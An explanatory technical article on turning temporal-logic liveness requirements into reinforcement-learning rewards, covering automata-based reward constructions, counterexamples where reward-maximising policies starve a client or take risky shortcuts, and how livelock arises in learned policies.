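# Turning temporal-logic liveness requirements into reinforcement-learning objectives, and the risk of livelock in learned policies

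## Liveness, livelock and the models used to describe them

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing, a robot reaching its charging station, or a server answering every request. The term comes from the study of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time and share resources. It is now also used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a controller, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designer assigns to each step. Turning a liveness requirement into rewards is difficult because reward accumulates step by step, whereas the requirement applies to an entire endless run. An agent can therefore collect a lot of reward without ever doing what its designer required. An agent that keeps acting forever without making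 progress towards the requirement is in livelock.

Suppose a server has two clients, and both always have another job waiting. A job for client A takes one step and a job for client B takes three. The owner wants the server to keep serving both clients for ever, and gives the controller a reward of 1 for each finished job. A controller that serves only A finishes one job per step, while one that alternates between the clients finishes two jobs every four steps, or 0.5 per step. Serving only A therefore gets twice as much reward as alternating, so a learner that maximises this reward perfectly will learn to neglect B.

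### Safety and liveness

Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport traces the pair to two properties that Robert Floyd had proved for ordinary programs in 1967. Partial correctness means that a program gives the right answer if it stops, and termination means that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader versions of both properties. He took the names from Petri nets, an older model of concurrent systems in which they have somewhat different meanings.

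The definitions of safety and liveness stayed informal for several years. Lamport defined safety formally in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program halts, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Both definitions use finite prefixes of these sequences, which represent what an observer could have seen up to some moment.

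- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols: if σ ∉ P, then σ has a finite prefix α such that αβ ∉ P for every infinite sequence β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P. In symbols: for every finite α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

Mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use the same resource at once, is a safety property. If two processes break this rule, they first do so at a specific moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. Termination and guaranteed service are liveness properties. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives a minimal example, the requirement that a variable x equals 3 at some time. No finite record can show that this requirement has been violated, because x might still become 3 in the next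 step.

Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. "Stay on the road until you reach the depot" forbids leaving the road too early, which is a safety property, and requires arrival, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all sequences except those that are in C but not in P. The intersection of C and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because otherwise some finite prefix would have all its continuations in C but outside P. Removing those continuations from C would leave a smaller safety property containing P, which contradicts the choice of C.

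Liveness properties can conflict. For example, "from some point on, serve only A" and "from some point on, serve only B" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider report that the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked their definition for this reason.

A learning agent can make a liveness requirement impossible to satisfy with a single step, because the definition of liveness covers all conceivable continuations, including those the system does not allow. Lamport describes a system in which x starts at 1 and each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7, with the requirement that x be odd infinitely often. This is a liveness property, since odd values could follow any finite list of numbers. In that system, however, a single multiplication by 2 makes x even permanently. Similarly, a robot that must eventually reach its goal has a pure liveness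 requirement, but if there is a pit on the way, one wrong step can make the goal permanently unreachable.

### Temporal logic

Pnueli (1977) proposed a logic for such requirements in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, published the same year as Lamport's paper. Earlier work on correctness had dealt with programs that end and produce a result. Pnueli had operating systems in mind, for which halting is abnormal and correct behaviour means responding to each request. He reduces correctness to invariance (a condition holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows).

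Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, describes infinite sequences with a few operators. X p means that p holds at the next step, G p means that p always holds, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. The operators can be nested, and the order of nesting affects the formula's meaning.

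| Formula | In words | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | The agent reaches the goal at some time | An infinite run that never touches the goal |
| GF a | Event a happens infinitely often | A run in which a never happens, or happens for a last time |
| FG a | From some step on, a holds for ever | A run in which a keeps failing, however rarely |
| G(request → F grant) | A grant follows every request, whenever it comes | A run with a request that no grant ever follows |

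A lamp that blinks forever satisfies GF on and violates FG on. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses some classic control tasks in this notation. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, a safety property. Driving an underpowered car out of a valley is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is FG up.

Let a mean that the server completes a job for client A, and b that it completes a job for client B. The owner's requirement is GF a ∧ GF b, where ∧ means "and". Because both clients always have work waiting, applying G(request → F grant) to each client gives the same requirement.

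None of these formulas contains a deadline. GF b holds whether B gets a job done every four steps or waits a year, then ten years, then a hundred between jobs. Pnueli set response time aside as a separate subject. A requirement with a deadline, such as "a grant within ten steps of each request", is a safety property, since ten steps without a grant after a request violate it. Engineers who know a sensible deadline can therefore often avoid liveness requirements, which are for cases where no particular bound is right or nobody knows one.

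### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

Deadlock, in which no party can act, is one of several ways a system can fail to make progress. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives the example of driverless vehicles on a track, each waiting for a section that another occupies. The dissertation repeats four necessary conditions for deadlock that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971: the parties need exclusive use of resources, they hold what they have while they wait for more, nobody can take a resource away from them, and they wait in a circle, each for a resource that the next one holds.

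In livelock, the parties keep acting but make no progress. Müller's example is a pair of storage machines that head for the same shelf. Each detects the coming collision and backs away to let the other pass, then both try again. Two machines with identical rules can repeat this indefinitely, whereas people who meet in a corridor and step aside in the same direction do it for only a second or two.

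Starvation is a narrower failure in which the system keeps serving others but never serves one particular party. For example, a server that always picks A is fully utilised while B waits forever.

Ho, Smith and Hand (2005), in *On deadlock, livelock, and forward progress*, treat deadlock and livelock together as a lack of forward progress, and describe a framework that detects this lack in distributed systems. The distinction between the two still matters for specification. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock occurs at an identifiable moment. They list freedom from starvation as a liveness property. No finite log can establish that B is starved, because the server might turn to B next.

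### Environments, policies and rewards

Defining exactly when a learned controller is in livelock requires a model of the environment in which it acts. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Labels record which events or conditions hold.

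The server needs three states. In *free*, the controller chooses between serving A and starting a job for B. Serving A takes one step, labelled a, and leads back to *free*. Starting on B leads to *B1* (one step of work done), then to *B2*, then back to *free*, with the label b on the last step. Every transition here has probability 1, though most applications involve chance.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may depend on the whole history and may involve random choices. A positional policy, the simplest kind, always gives the same action in a given state, whatever the history. Since the server has a real choice only in *free*, it has just two positional policies, "always A" and "always B", and each starves a client. Alternating between the clients requires one bit of memory to record whose turn it is. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a system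 with random transitions and no choices left to make. The policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run of this chain meets the requirement.

Reinforcement learning usually ranks policies by discounted reward or limit-average reward. Discounted reward is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is below one. Limit-average reward is the long-run reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per finished job, "always A" has a discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Alternation yields rewards in steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, so its discounted reward is (1 + γ³)/(1 − γ⁴), or about 5.03. The limit averages are 1 and 0.5, respectively. Changing the discount factor will not reverse the order, because "always A" yields the largest possible reward in every step.

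One compromise between the two policies is for the server to complete k jobs for A, then one for B, and repeat. It finishes k + 1 jobs in k + 3 steps, which for k = 97 is 0.98 per step. Every such policy satisfies GF a ∧ GF b with certainty, and raising k always increases the average reward, so none is best. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-state environment with the same structure. There, a policy whose gaps between required visits grow without limit meets the requirement and still reaches the full average reward of 1. This requires unbounded memory, because any finite-memory policy that meets the requirement loses a fixed share of the reward. On the server, B would never be starved in the formal sense, but it would wait longer after every job.

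### Automata and the product

An agent that sees only the server's three states cannot tell how much progress has been made toward meeting the requirement. The usual remedy is to add a small automaton that tracks this progress. A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them as events occur. Some of its transitions are marked "accepting", and it accepts an infinite sequence if some run on that sequence takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Büchi automata can express exactly the omega-regular properties, which include every property expressible in LTL.

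An automaton for GF a ∧ GF b needs only two states, *A due*, where it starts, and *B due*. It stays in *A due* until a occurs, then moves to *B due*, where it stays until b occurs and then returns to *A due*. This return is the only accepting transition, and each time it occurs, both clients have had a job done since the last time.

Under "always A", the events are a, a, a and so on. The first a moves the automaton to *B due* and later ones leave it there, so it never takes the accepting transition. Under alternation, the events repeat every four steps: a, nothing, nothing, b. The a moves the automaton to *B due*, where it stays for the two empty steps, and the b takes it back through the accepting transition. The automaton takes that transition once every four steps forever, so it accepts the run.

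This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each event leads from the current state to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some omega-regular properties, such as FG a, so researchers use Rabin automata or limit-deterministic Büchi automata for those. Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider later showed how to split any Büchi automaton into one for a safety property and one for a liveness property, so that the original accepts a sequence exactly when both of the new automata accept it.

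The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton in parallel. Each of its states is a pair, such as (*free*, *B due*), and each action updates both parts. The server has three states and the automaton has two, so the product has six. A positional policy on the product can serve A in (*free*, *A due*) and start on B in (*free*, *B due*). No positional policy on the server alone can do this, because it lacks the bit of memory that the automaton provides.

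### End components

The remaining question is which policies on the product take accepting transitions infinitely often. The key notion is the end component, a set of states and actions within which an agent can remain forever and reach every state from every other. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, build on two facts about end components from earlier work. First, under any policy, a run settles in some end component with probability one. Second, an agent inside an end component has a policy that stays there and, with probability one, visits every state and takes every action in it infinitely often.

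An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. A run that satisfies the requirement takes some accepting transition infinitely often, so the end component in which it settles must be accepting. Conversely, an agent in an accepting end component can satisfy the requirement with certainty, for instance by taking every action in the component infinitely often. The highest possible satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. If the transition probabilities are known, standard algorithms can compute it by using graph search to find the accepting components and linear programming to find the best way of reaching them. Reinforcement learning is used when the transition probabilities are unknown.

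In the server's product, all six states together form an accepting end component. The server starts inside it, so whether it meets the requirement depends on what the controller does there. The component contains smaller end components, including two that lack the accepting transition. One is the single state (*free*, *B due*) with the action "serve A", where "always A" settles. The other consists of the three *A due* states with the action "start B", where "always B" settles.

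In other tasks, the difficulty is reaching the accepting transitions, and a reward that counts them can then favor the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any. The first satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, yet the second has the higher average number of accepting transitions per step (0.5, compared with 0.1).

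Livelock can also be defined exactly in these terms. A policy with finite memory, the environment and the automaton together form a finite Markov chain. With probability one, a run of this chain enters a closed set of states, which it can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. If the set contains an accepting transition, the run satisfies the requirement. If it contains none, the run is in livelock if the system keeps acting and in deadlock if it can only wait. The probability of livelock under the policy is the probability of entering a closed set that has no accepting transition and in which the system keeps acting.

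For alternation, the closed set is a cycle of four product states that includes the accepting transition. For "always A", it is the single state (*free*, *B due*), and the server works in every step. By the formal definition, the starvation of B is therefore a form of livelock, although the server's work benefits A. If the server may also abandon B's job after one step, a policy can produce a purer form of livelock by repeatedly starting and dropping that job, which moves it between two states forever without finishing any job.

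Whether a policy is in livelock in this sense depends on the requirement. If the owner asked only for GF a, "always A" would satisfy the requirement. The definition also depends on the setting being finite. The policy with ever longer gaps between B's jobs never settles into a finite closed set, because its memory keeps growing.

### Fairness assumptions

Proofs of liveness nearly always rely on an assumption about something outside the program. Lamport models a multiprocess program as a series of steps, with an arbitrary choice of which process moves at each step. This allows executions in which the same process moves every time. Such executions don't invalidate safety proofs, but Lamport notes that they "must be disallowed to prove liveness properties", since a process that never moves makes no progress. Pnueli similarly requires that the scheduler not delay a processor indefinitely while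 that processor is able to proceed. These are fairness assumptions, which rule out runs in which the environment withholds an opportunity for ever.

Fairness assumptions come in different strengths. For example, a scheduler outside the controller's influence may decide when B's work runs, and the work may be able to run only while a data link is up. Under weak fairness, B's work runs infinitely often if the link stays up from some time on. Under strong fairness, it does so even if the link keeps failing, as long as the link comes back infinitely often. If the link is up only every other step, strong fairness therefore guarantees that B's work runs, but weak fairness does not. Lamport calls an assumption fair only if every finite sequence of permitted steps can be continued in a way that satisfies it. In the multiplication example, the requirement that x be odd infinitely often fails this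 condition, because a permitted step can make it impossible to satisfy.

In an MDP, the transition probabilities often make a separate fairness assumption unnecessary. For example, if the link is up with probability 0.1 in each step, independently of the past, then with probability one it is up infinitely often. This relies on the model's assumption that the probability stays fixed and above zero, which may not hold if an attacker controls the link or a second agent is still learning.

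In Lamport's setting, the scheduler is part of the environment, and a proof may assume that it is fair. In the reinforcement-learning example, the server's controller is itself the scheduler, so training has to make it fair. The policy "always A" produces the run that Lamport's assumption excludes, in which the same process moves every time. Where the outcome also depends on the environment, the designer can write an assumption about the environment into the formula. For example, GF link → GF b means that if the link comes up infinitely often, B gets infinitely many jobs done. However, a controller that can switch the link off can satisfy this formula by keeping it off and never serving B.

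## First rewards derived from automata, 2014 to 2018

In the server example, the owner's reward of 1 per finished job had no connection to the formula GF a ∧ GF b. Researchers have tried to avoid such mismatches by computing the reward from the formula. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) did so with Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular property, so the method covers all of LTL.

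### Rewards from Rabin pairs

The method first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and forms its product with the environment. The designer then picks one of the automaton's acceptance pairs, each of which has a good set and a bad set of states. Product states in the good set yield a positive reward, those in the bad set yield a negative one, and all others yield zero. A learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward. The designer repeats this for each pair, which gives one policy per pair, and then examines the closed sets of the resulting Markov chains to check whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

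Sadigh and colleagues claimed that this search succeeds whenever some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. According to their theorem, there is then a pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does so, as long as the discount factor is close enough to one and the penalty is large enough. The idea is that with a discount factor near one, endless visits to the good set outweigh any finite loss of reward on the way there, while a large penalty makes endless visits to the bad set not worthwhile. For cases where no policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, they only conjectured that suitable rewards would lead to the policy with the highest satisfaction probability.

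They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. The agent could choose only a diagonal direction, and it then randomly moved to one of two neighbouring cells or stayed put. With rewards of 500 and −500, a discount factor of 0.98 and 600 trials of 200 steps, the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied the formula.

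The second task was controlling the signals at two intersections. The formula required the queues on the two east–west links to stay at 30 vehicles or fewer from some time on, and the queue on each north–south link to fall to 10 or fewer infinitely often. The second condition prevents starvation of north–south traffic. A fixed signal cycle failed to meet the requirement, and so did the best controller for an approximate model of the traffic. After further learning on the true traffic model, the controller often met it.

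### Two counterexamples

The automata for both tasks had only one pair, so neither task tested the choice between pairs. Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that the claim is false and fails in two ways.

Their first counterexample is a two-by-two grid. In each cell, the agent can rest, which leaves it where it is, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. It starts in a corner. The other cell in its row is labelled g₀, the other cell in its column is labelled g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell, labelled b, is forbidden. The formula (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G¬b, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", requires the agent to settle in the g₀ cell or the g₁ cell without ever entering the forbidden one.

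Going once and then resting satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and the first pair's reward is positive only in the g₀ cell. If chance puts the agent in the g₁ cell, the best policy under this reward is to go again. Going again leads back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the forbidden cell with probability p. The probability V of ending up in the g₀ cell therefore satisfies V = p + (1 − p)²V, so V = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the second pair gives 1/(1 + p). Both values are below 1 for 0 < p < 1, and both equal 2/3 at p = 0.5.

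The error comes from Sadigh and colleagues' claim, stated without proof, that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 exactly when a single pair fits all the closed sets in which its runs can settle. Each closed set may need its own pair. The perfect policy on the grid has two closed sets, one for each labelled cell, and the designer must pick a pair before chance determines which set a run settles in. Adding up the rewards of several pairs does not solve the problem in general. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that rewards taken directly from a Rabin automaton, without extra memory, cannot be correct in every environment.

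The second counterexample has only one pair, with an empty bad set. The formula is GF g ∧ G¬b, and the environment has four cells. In the starting cell, one action allows certain success and the other is a gamble that depends on a probability p. If every accepting transition earns the same reward, the policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble whenever p > 1/2.

Average reward favours accepting often over accepting with certainty. Suppose a safe route takes an accepting transition every other step, while a risky route with probability p takes one at every step and otherwise ends in a trap. The average rewards are then 1/2 and p, so at p = 0.6 the reward favours a policy that fails in 40% of runs. Raising the discount factor does not help, because the policy with the best average is also the best for discount factors close to one.

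The 2014 proof does not account for such traps. It compares two policies at a state where the reward-maximising policy is stuck and assumes that the satisfying policy would earn more from there, but in a trap no policy earns any reward.

In this counterexample, the designer could choose an automaton whose bad set includes the trap, because entering a forbidden cell is an identifiable event. The designer has no such option when the requirement is pure liveness. Suppose the formula is just GF g and the gamble may end in a corridor where g never occurs. An agent that wanders there is in livelock, but the designer could penalise only steps without g, which also occur in successful runs between visits to g.

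### Limit-deterministic automata

Hahn and colleagues repaired the method in two stages. They first replaced the Rabin automaton with a Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions and so removes the choice between pairs. However, formulas such as FG a need a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which can allow several transitions for the same input, and the right choice of transition can depend on events that have not yet happened when the controller must choose.

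A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) can guess, or choose nondeterministically, only until it enters its final part. That part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions and cannot be left. An LDBA for FG a can have a waiting state, where it can remain on any input, and a committed state, where each a triggers an accepting transition. Moving from waiting to committed amounts to guessing that a will hold from then on. If a then fails even once, the automaton rejects the run.

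In the product, this guess becomes an extra action for the agent. Guessing too early can make the run fail, but waiting does no harm as long as the agent commits eventually. On the two-by-two grid, the agent can go once, see which cell it has reached, and then commit to g₀ or g₁. The policy thus includes the choice that the 2014 method required before training.

Some LDBAs are unsuitable because they require guesses that no controller can make from past events alone. Hahn and colleagues therefore used a 2015 construction that avoids this problem. For the automata it produces, some positional policy on the product achieves the highest satisfaction probability possible in the environment.

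### The sink construction

The second stage makes the reward independent of how often accepting transitions occur. During training only, Hahn and colleagues add a sink state to the product, which the agent can never leave, and choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, it falls into the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues with probability ζ. The sink yields a reward of 1 per step and all other states yield nothing, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the sink.

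A run avoids the sink through n accepting transitions with probability ζⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A policy that keeps taking accepting transitions therefore reaches the sink with probability 1, whether it takes one every step or one every thousand steps. On the server with ζ = 0.99, alternating between the clients reaches the sink after 100 accepting transitions on average, or about 400 steps. "Always A" never reaches it. In the example with the trap, the safe route now has value 1, and the gamble has value p, plus a bonus if it takes any accepting transitions on the way to the trap.

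This bonus is the only error in the construction, and it shrinks as ζ approaches 1. Let S be a policy's true satisfaction probability, V its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles in a closed set. Then

S ≤ V ≤ S + (1 − ζ)f.

The lower bound holds because satisfying runs reach the sink with probability 1. The upper bound holds because each accepting transition before the run settles adds at most 1 − ζ to the probability of reaching the sink early.

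This leads to the main theorem, which states that for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof need only compare positional policies, and a finite product has finitely many. Let δ be the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best, and let N be the largest value of f for any policy. If (1 − ζ)N is less than δ, no bonus can make an inferior policy more likely to reach the sink than the best one. For example, if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, the next best succeeds with probability 0.8 and N is 50, any ζ above 0.998 is high enough. The designer cannot calculate this threshold without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, and later proofs showed that no threshold works for all environments.

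If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for any ζ every optimal policy does too. The satisfying policy reaches the sink with probability 1, so every optimal policy must also do so. A policy that may settle in a closed set without accepting transitions has a lower probability of reaching the sink. The path to such a set contains a finite number k of accepting transitions, and the run passes all of them without entering the sink with probability ζᵏ, which is above zero. Once in the closed set, it can never reach the sink.

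### Livelock despite correct values

The theorem compares whole policies, but many learning algorithms evaluate individual actions. Q-learning, a standard example, estimates the value of each action in each state. In the sink construction, this value is the highest probability of reaching the sink after taking that action. The agent can end up in livelock even if every estimate is exactly right.

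Hahn and colleagues give an example with a single product state and two actions, a and b, that both lead back to that state. Only action a takes an accepting transition. Both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes b now can still take action a later. A greedy agent, which always picks an action with the highest value, may therefore pick b every time and never take an accepting transition.

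On the server, this problem affects every decision. Whatever the controller does next, it can still serve both clients for ever afterwards, so every action in every product state has value 1. If the controller breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and that action is "serve A", it will starve B even though its value estimates are correct. The values include no penalty for delay, so serving B now and serving B later have the same value.

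Hahn and colleagues solve this by having the agent choose uniformly at random among all actions that share the highest value. In the one-state example, the agent then takes action a in about half of all steps. The server's controller picks one of the two clients at random whenever it is free, and with probability one it completes infinitely many jobs for both.

Mixing works in every finite product. From any state with a value above zero, some sequence of highest-value actions can lead to an accepting transition. The mixed policy has a positive probability of following that sequence each time it visits the state, so it cannot stay among such states for ever without taking accepting transitions. But learned estimates are rarely exactly equal, so in practice the software must treat nearly equal values as ties.

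### Experiments with Mungojerrie

Hahn and colleagues implemented their method in a tool called Mungojerrie. The tool reads a model of the environment and an automaton, and a standard learning algorithm interacts with both without access to the transition probabilities. A model checker that does have access to them then calculates the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the requirement, and the result can reveal livelock.

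One of their experiments, called "deferred", shows why the choice of ζ matters in practice, although any value should work in theory. The agent chooses once, between actions a and b. Action a always fails because it leads through a chain of accepting transitions to an end component that has none. Action b always succeeds because it leads through a chain without accepting transitions to an accepting end component. The researchers ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each and averaged the results of five runs for each value of ζ.

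When ζ was close to 0, an agent that chose a nearly always fell into the sink before the end of the chain. The estimates for a and b were almost the same, so the tool mixed the two actions, and the resulting policy had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ increased, the estimate for a fell until the tool no longer treated the actions as tied, and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for a reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. Treating similar values as ties prevents livelock on the server, but here it made the policy fail half the time.

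In a chain with 20 accepting transitions, for example, the probability of falling into the sink along the way is 1 − ζ²⁰, which is about 0.999999 for ζ = 0.5 and 0.18 for ζ = 0.99. Higher values of ζ therefore make the two actions easier to tell apart, but they also make rewards rarer. With ζ = 0.9999, reaching the sink takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average, and the probability of reaching it in an 80-step episode is below 1% even if every step is accepting.

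The researchers tested 21 models, and the model checker confirmed the highest satisfaction probability that the learning algorithm had found for each. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Task | Environment states | Automaton states | Highest satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twoPairs | First counterexample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| riskReward | Second counterexample | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| deferred | Choice between two chains | 41 | 1 | 1 |
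| grid5x5 | Grid task from 2014 | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| trafficNtk | Traffic task from 2014 | 122 | 9 | 1 |
| anothergrid | Collect three types of coupon while limiting penalties | 36 | 25 | 1 |
| frozenSmall | Reach a goal | 16 | 3 | 0.823 |

In 19 of the 21 models, some policy succeeds with certainty, so in theory any ζ works. Only frozenSmall and a model called dpenny, where the highest probability of success is 0.5, test whether ζ is above the threshold. All the models are small, and the traffic network is the largest.

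*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the tool. This version includes the Rabin rewards from 2014 for comparison, with a warning that they may produce suboptimal policies. The paper also shows that an agent can learn better with one automaton than with another for the same formula. The formula was FG x ∨ GF y, and the model had two long chains, one of which the agent entered at random. In one chain, x occurred for a long time and then only y did. The other chain reversed the order.

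With one of the automata, a long run of x's could make the agent commit too early to the guess that x would continue forever. After 2,000 episodes, it had usually learned a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.5. With the other automaton, it reliably learned a policy with a satisfaction probability of 1.

### The accepting frontier

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) had combined LDBAs with Q-learning earlier the same year. Both groups described their method as the first model-free one for such requirements. A model-free agent learns a policy without estimating transition probabilities, which the 2014 algorithm did estimate.

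The automata of Hasanbeig and colleagues can have several accepting sets, and a run must visit each infinitely often. The reward depends on the "accepting frontier", a list of the sets the agent still has to visit. Entering a set on the list earns a fixed reward and removes that set. When the agent enters the last remaining set, the list starts again with all the others. Returning to the same set therefore earns nothing until the agent has visited the rest.

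This reward ranks the server's policies correctly. Suppose jobs for A and jobs for B each correspond to one accepting set, the reward is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Always A" earns one reward in the first step and nothing afterwards, so its total is 1, compared with 10 under the owner's reward. Alternating still earns a reward for every job, so its total stays at about 5.03.

LDBAs can also be much smaller than Rabin automata. For formulas without a U inside a G, an LDBA's size is at most exponential in the formula's length, while a Rabin automaton's can be doubly exponential. For the 5-by-5 grid from 2014, Hasanbeig and colleagues needed 75 product states instead of 150, and they report obtaining the same trajectories after 50 iterations instead of 600.

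That grid was their only task that required the agent to keep returning to several places forever. In the others, the agent had to reach a target and sometimes stay there, or eat two pieces of food in Pac-Man without a ghost catching it. The Pac-Man agent found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning did not find one.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than those of the sink construction. The 2018 paper counts a policy as satisfying a formula if its satisfaction probability is above zero, so its theorem that learning finds a satisfying policy whenever one exists guarantees only a satisfaction probability above zero. According to another theorem, the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The proof treats the discounted reward as the satisfaction probability multiplied by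 a constant, but this factor depends on how quickly a policy completes each round of visits.

For example, suppose a safe policy completes a round every four steps. A riskier policy has a 0.6 probability of completing a round every two steps, and otherwise gets stuck. With a discount factor close to one, the riskier policy's expected return is about 1.2 times that of the safe policy. As in the second counterexample, maximizing return favors frequent acceptance over certain acceptance.

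In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) replied that Hahn and colleagues' criticism had overlooked two features of the algorithm, which learns in episodes and allows a discount factor of exactly one. Neither feature removes the problem in the example above. Without discounting, an endless successful run earns infinite total reward, so the safe policy and the gamble both have infinite expected reward. With fixed-length episodes, the total is finite, but the gamble still earns more because it completes more rounds.

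Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, limit the theorem to discount factors close enough to one. They also suggest discounting only at steps that earn a reward, so that delay no longer affects the total. This brings back the ties between actions, which their policies break at random. They do not guarantee optimal policies when neural networks estimate the values.

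The 2018 paper also covers formulas that no policy can satisfy. For these, it guarantees the closest policy, meaning the one that visits the most accepting sets, but does not ensure that the agent keeps visiting them. If a server has three clients and cannot serve one of them, the controller earns one reward for each of the other two. The third client then stays on the list forever, so the controller earns nothing more, whether or not it continues to serve the others.

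## Choosing discount factors so that reward tracks satisfaction, 2019 to 2024

The sink construction of 2018 yields no reward until the agent reaches the sink, so with ζ close to 1 most training episodes end without reward. From 2019 on, researchers looked for ways to reward the agent at every accepting step while keeping the total roughly equal to the satisfaction probability. In these schemes, the discount factor depends on whether each step is accepting.

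*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adapts the 2018 counterexample in which reward favours frequent acceptance over certain acceptance. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A to D, and earns a reward for each completed round. A loose electrical wire blocks the corridor between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by walking from A through D and C to B and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens the shorter route.

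If all corridors take equally long to cross, a safe round uses six corridors and a round after a repair uses four. The safe robot completes 1/6 of a round per corridor, or about 0.17. The robot that tries the repair succeeds four times in five, so it averages 0.8/4, or 0.2. With a discount factor close to one, the risky policy therefore receives more reward, although it fails in a fifth of runs.

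### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, use a scheme that they had introduced for MDPs in 2019. It has two discount factors, γB for accepting states and γ for all others, with γB < γ < 1. The return of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

G = R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …

where

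- R(s) = 1 − γB and Γ(s) = γB if s is accepting,
- R(s) = 0 and Γ(s) = γ otherwise.

A run that is always in accepting states has a return of (1 − γB)(1 + γB + γB² + …) = 1. Every other run has a return between 0 and 1. The reward at each accepting state is small, and the heavier discount γB applied there reduces the advantage of accepting often. The lighter discount γ applies at all other steps.

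Hahn and colleagues compared two policies in 2018. Policy *a* is certain to accept at every tenth step, while policy *b* has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and a 0.5 probability of never accepting. Ordinary discounting with a factor close to one favours *b*, even though only *a* is certain to accept infinitely often.

Under the two-discount reward, *b* is worth 0.5 whatever γ is, because its successful runs contain no other steps. Policy *a* passes through nine ordinary states before each acceptance, so its value is

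γ⁹(1 − γB) / (1 − γBγ⁹).

| γB | γ | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
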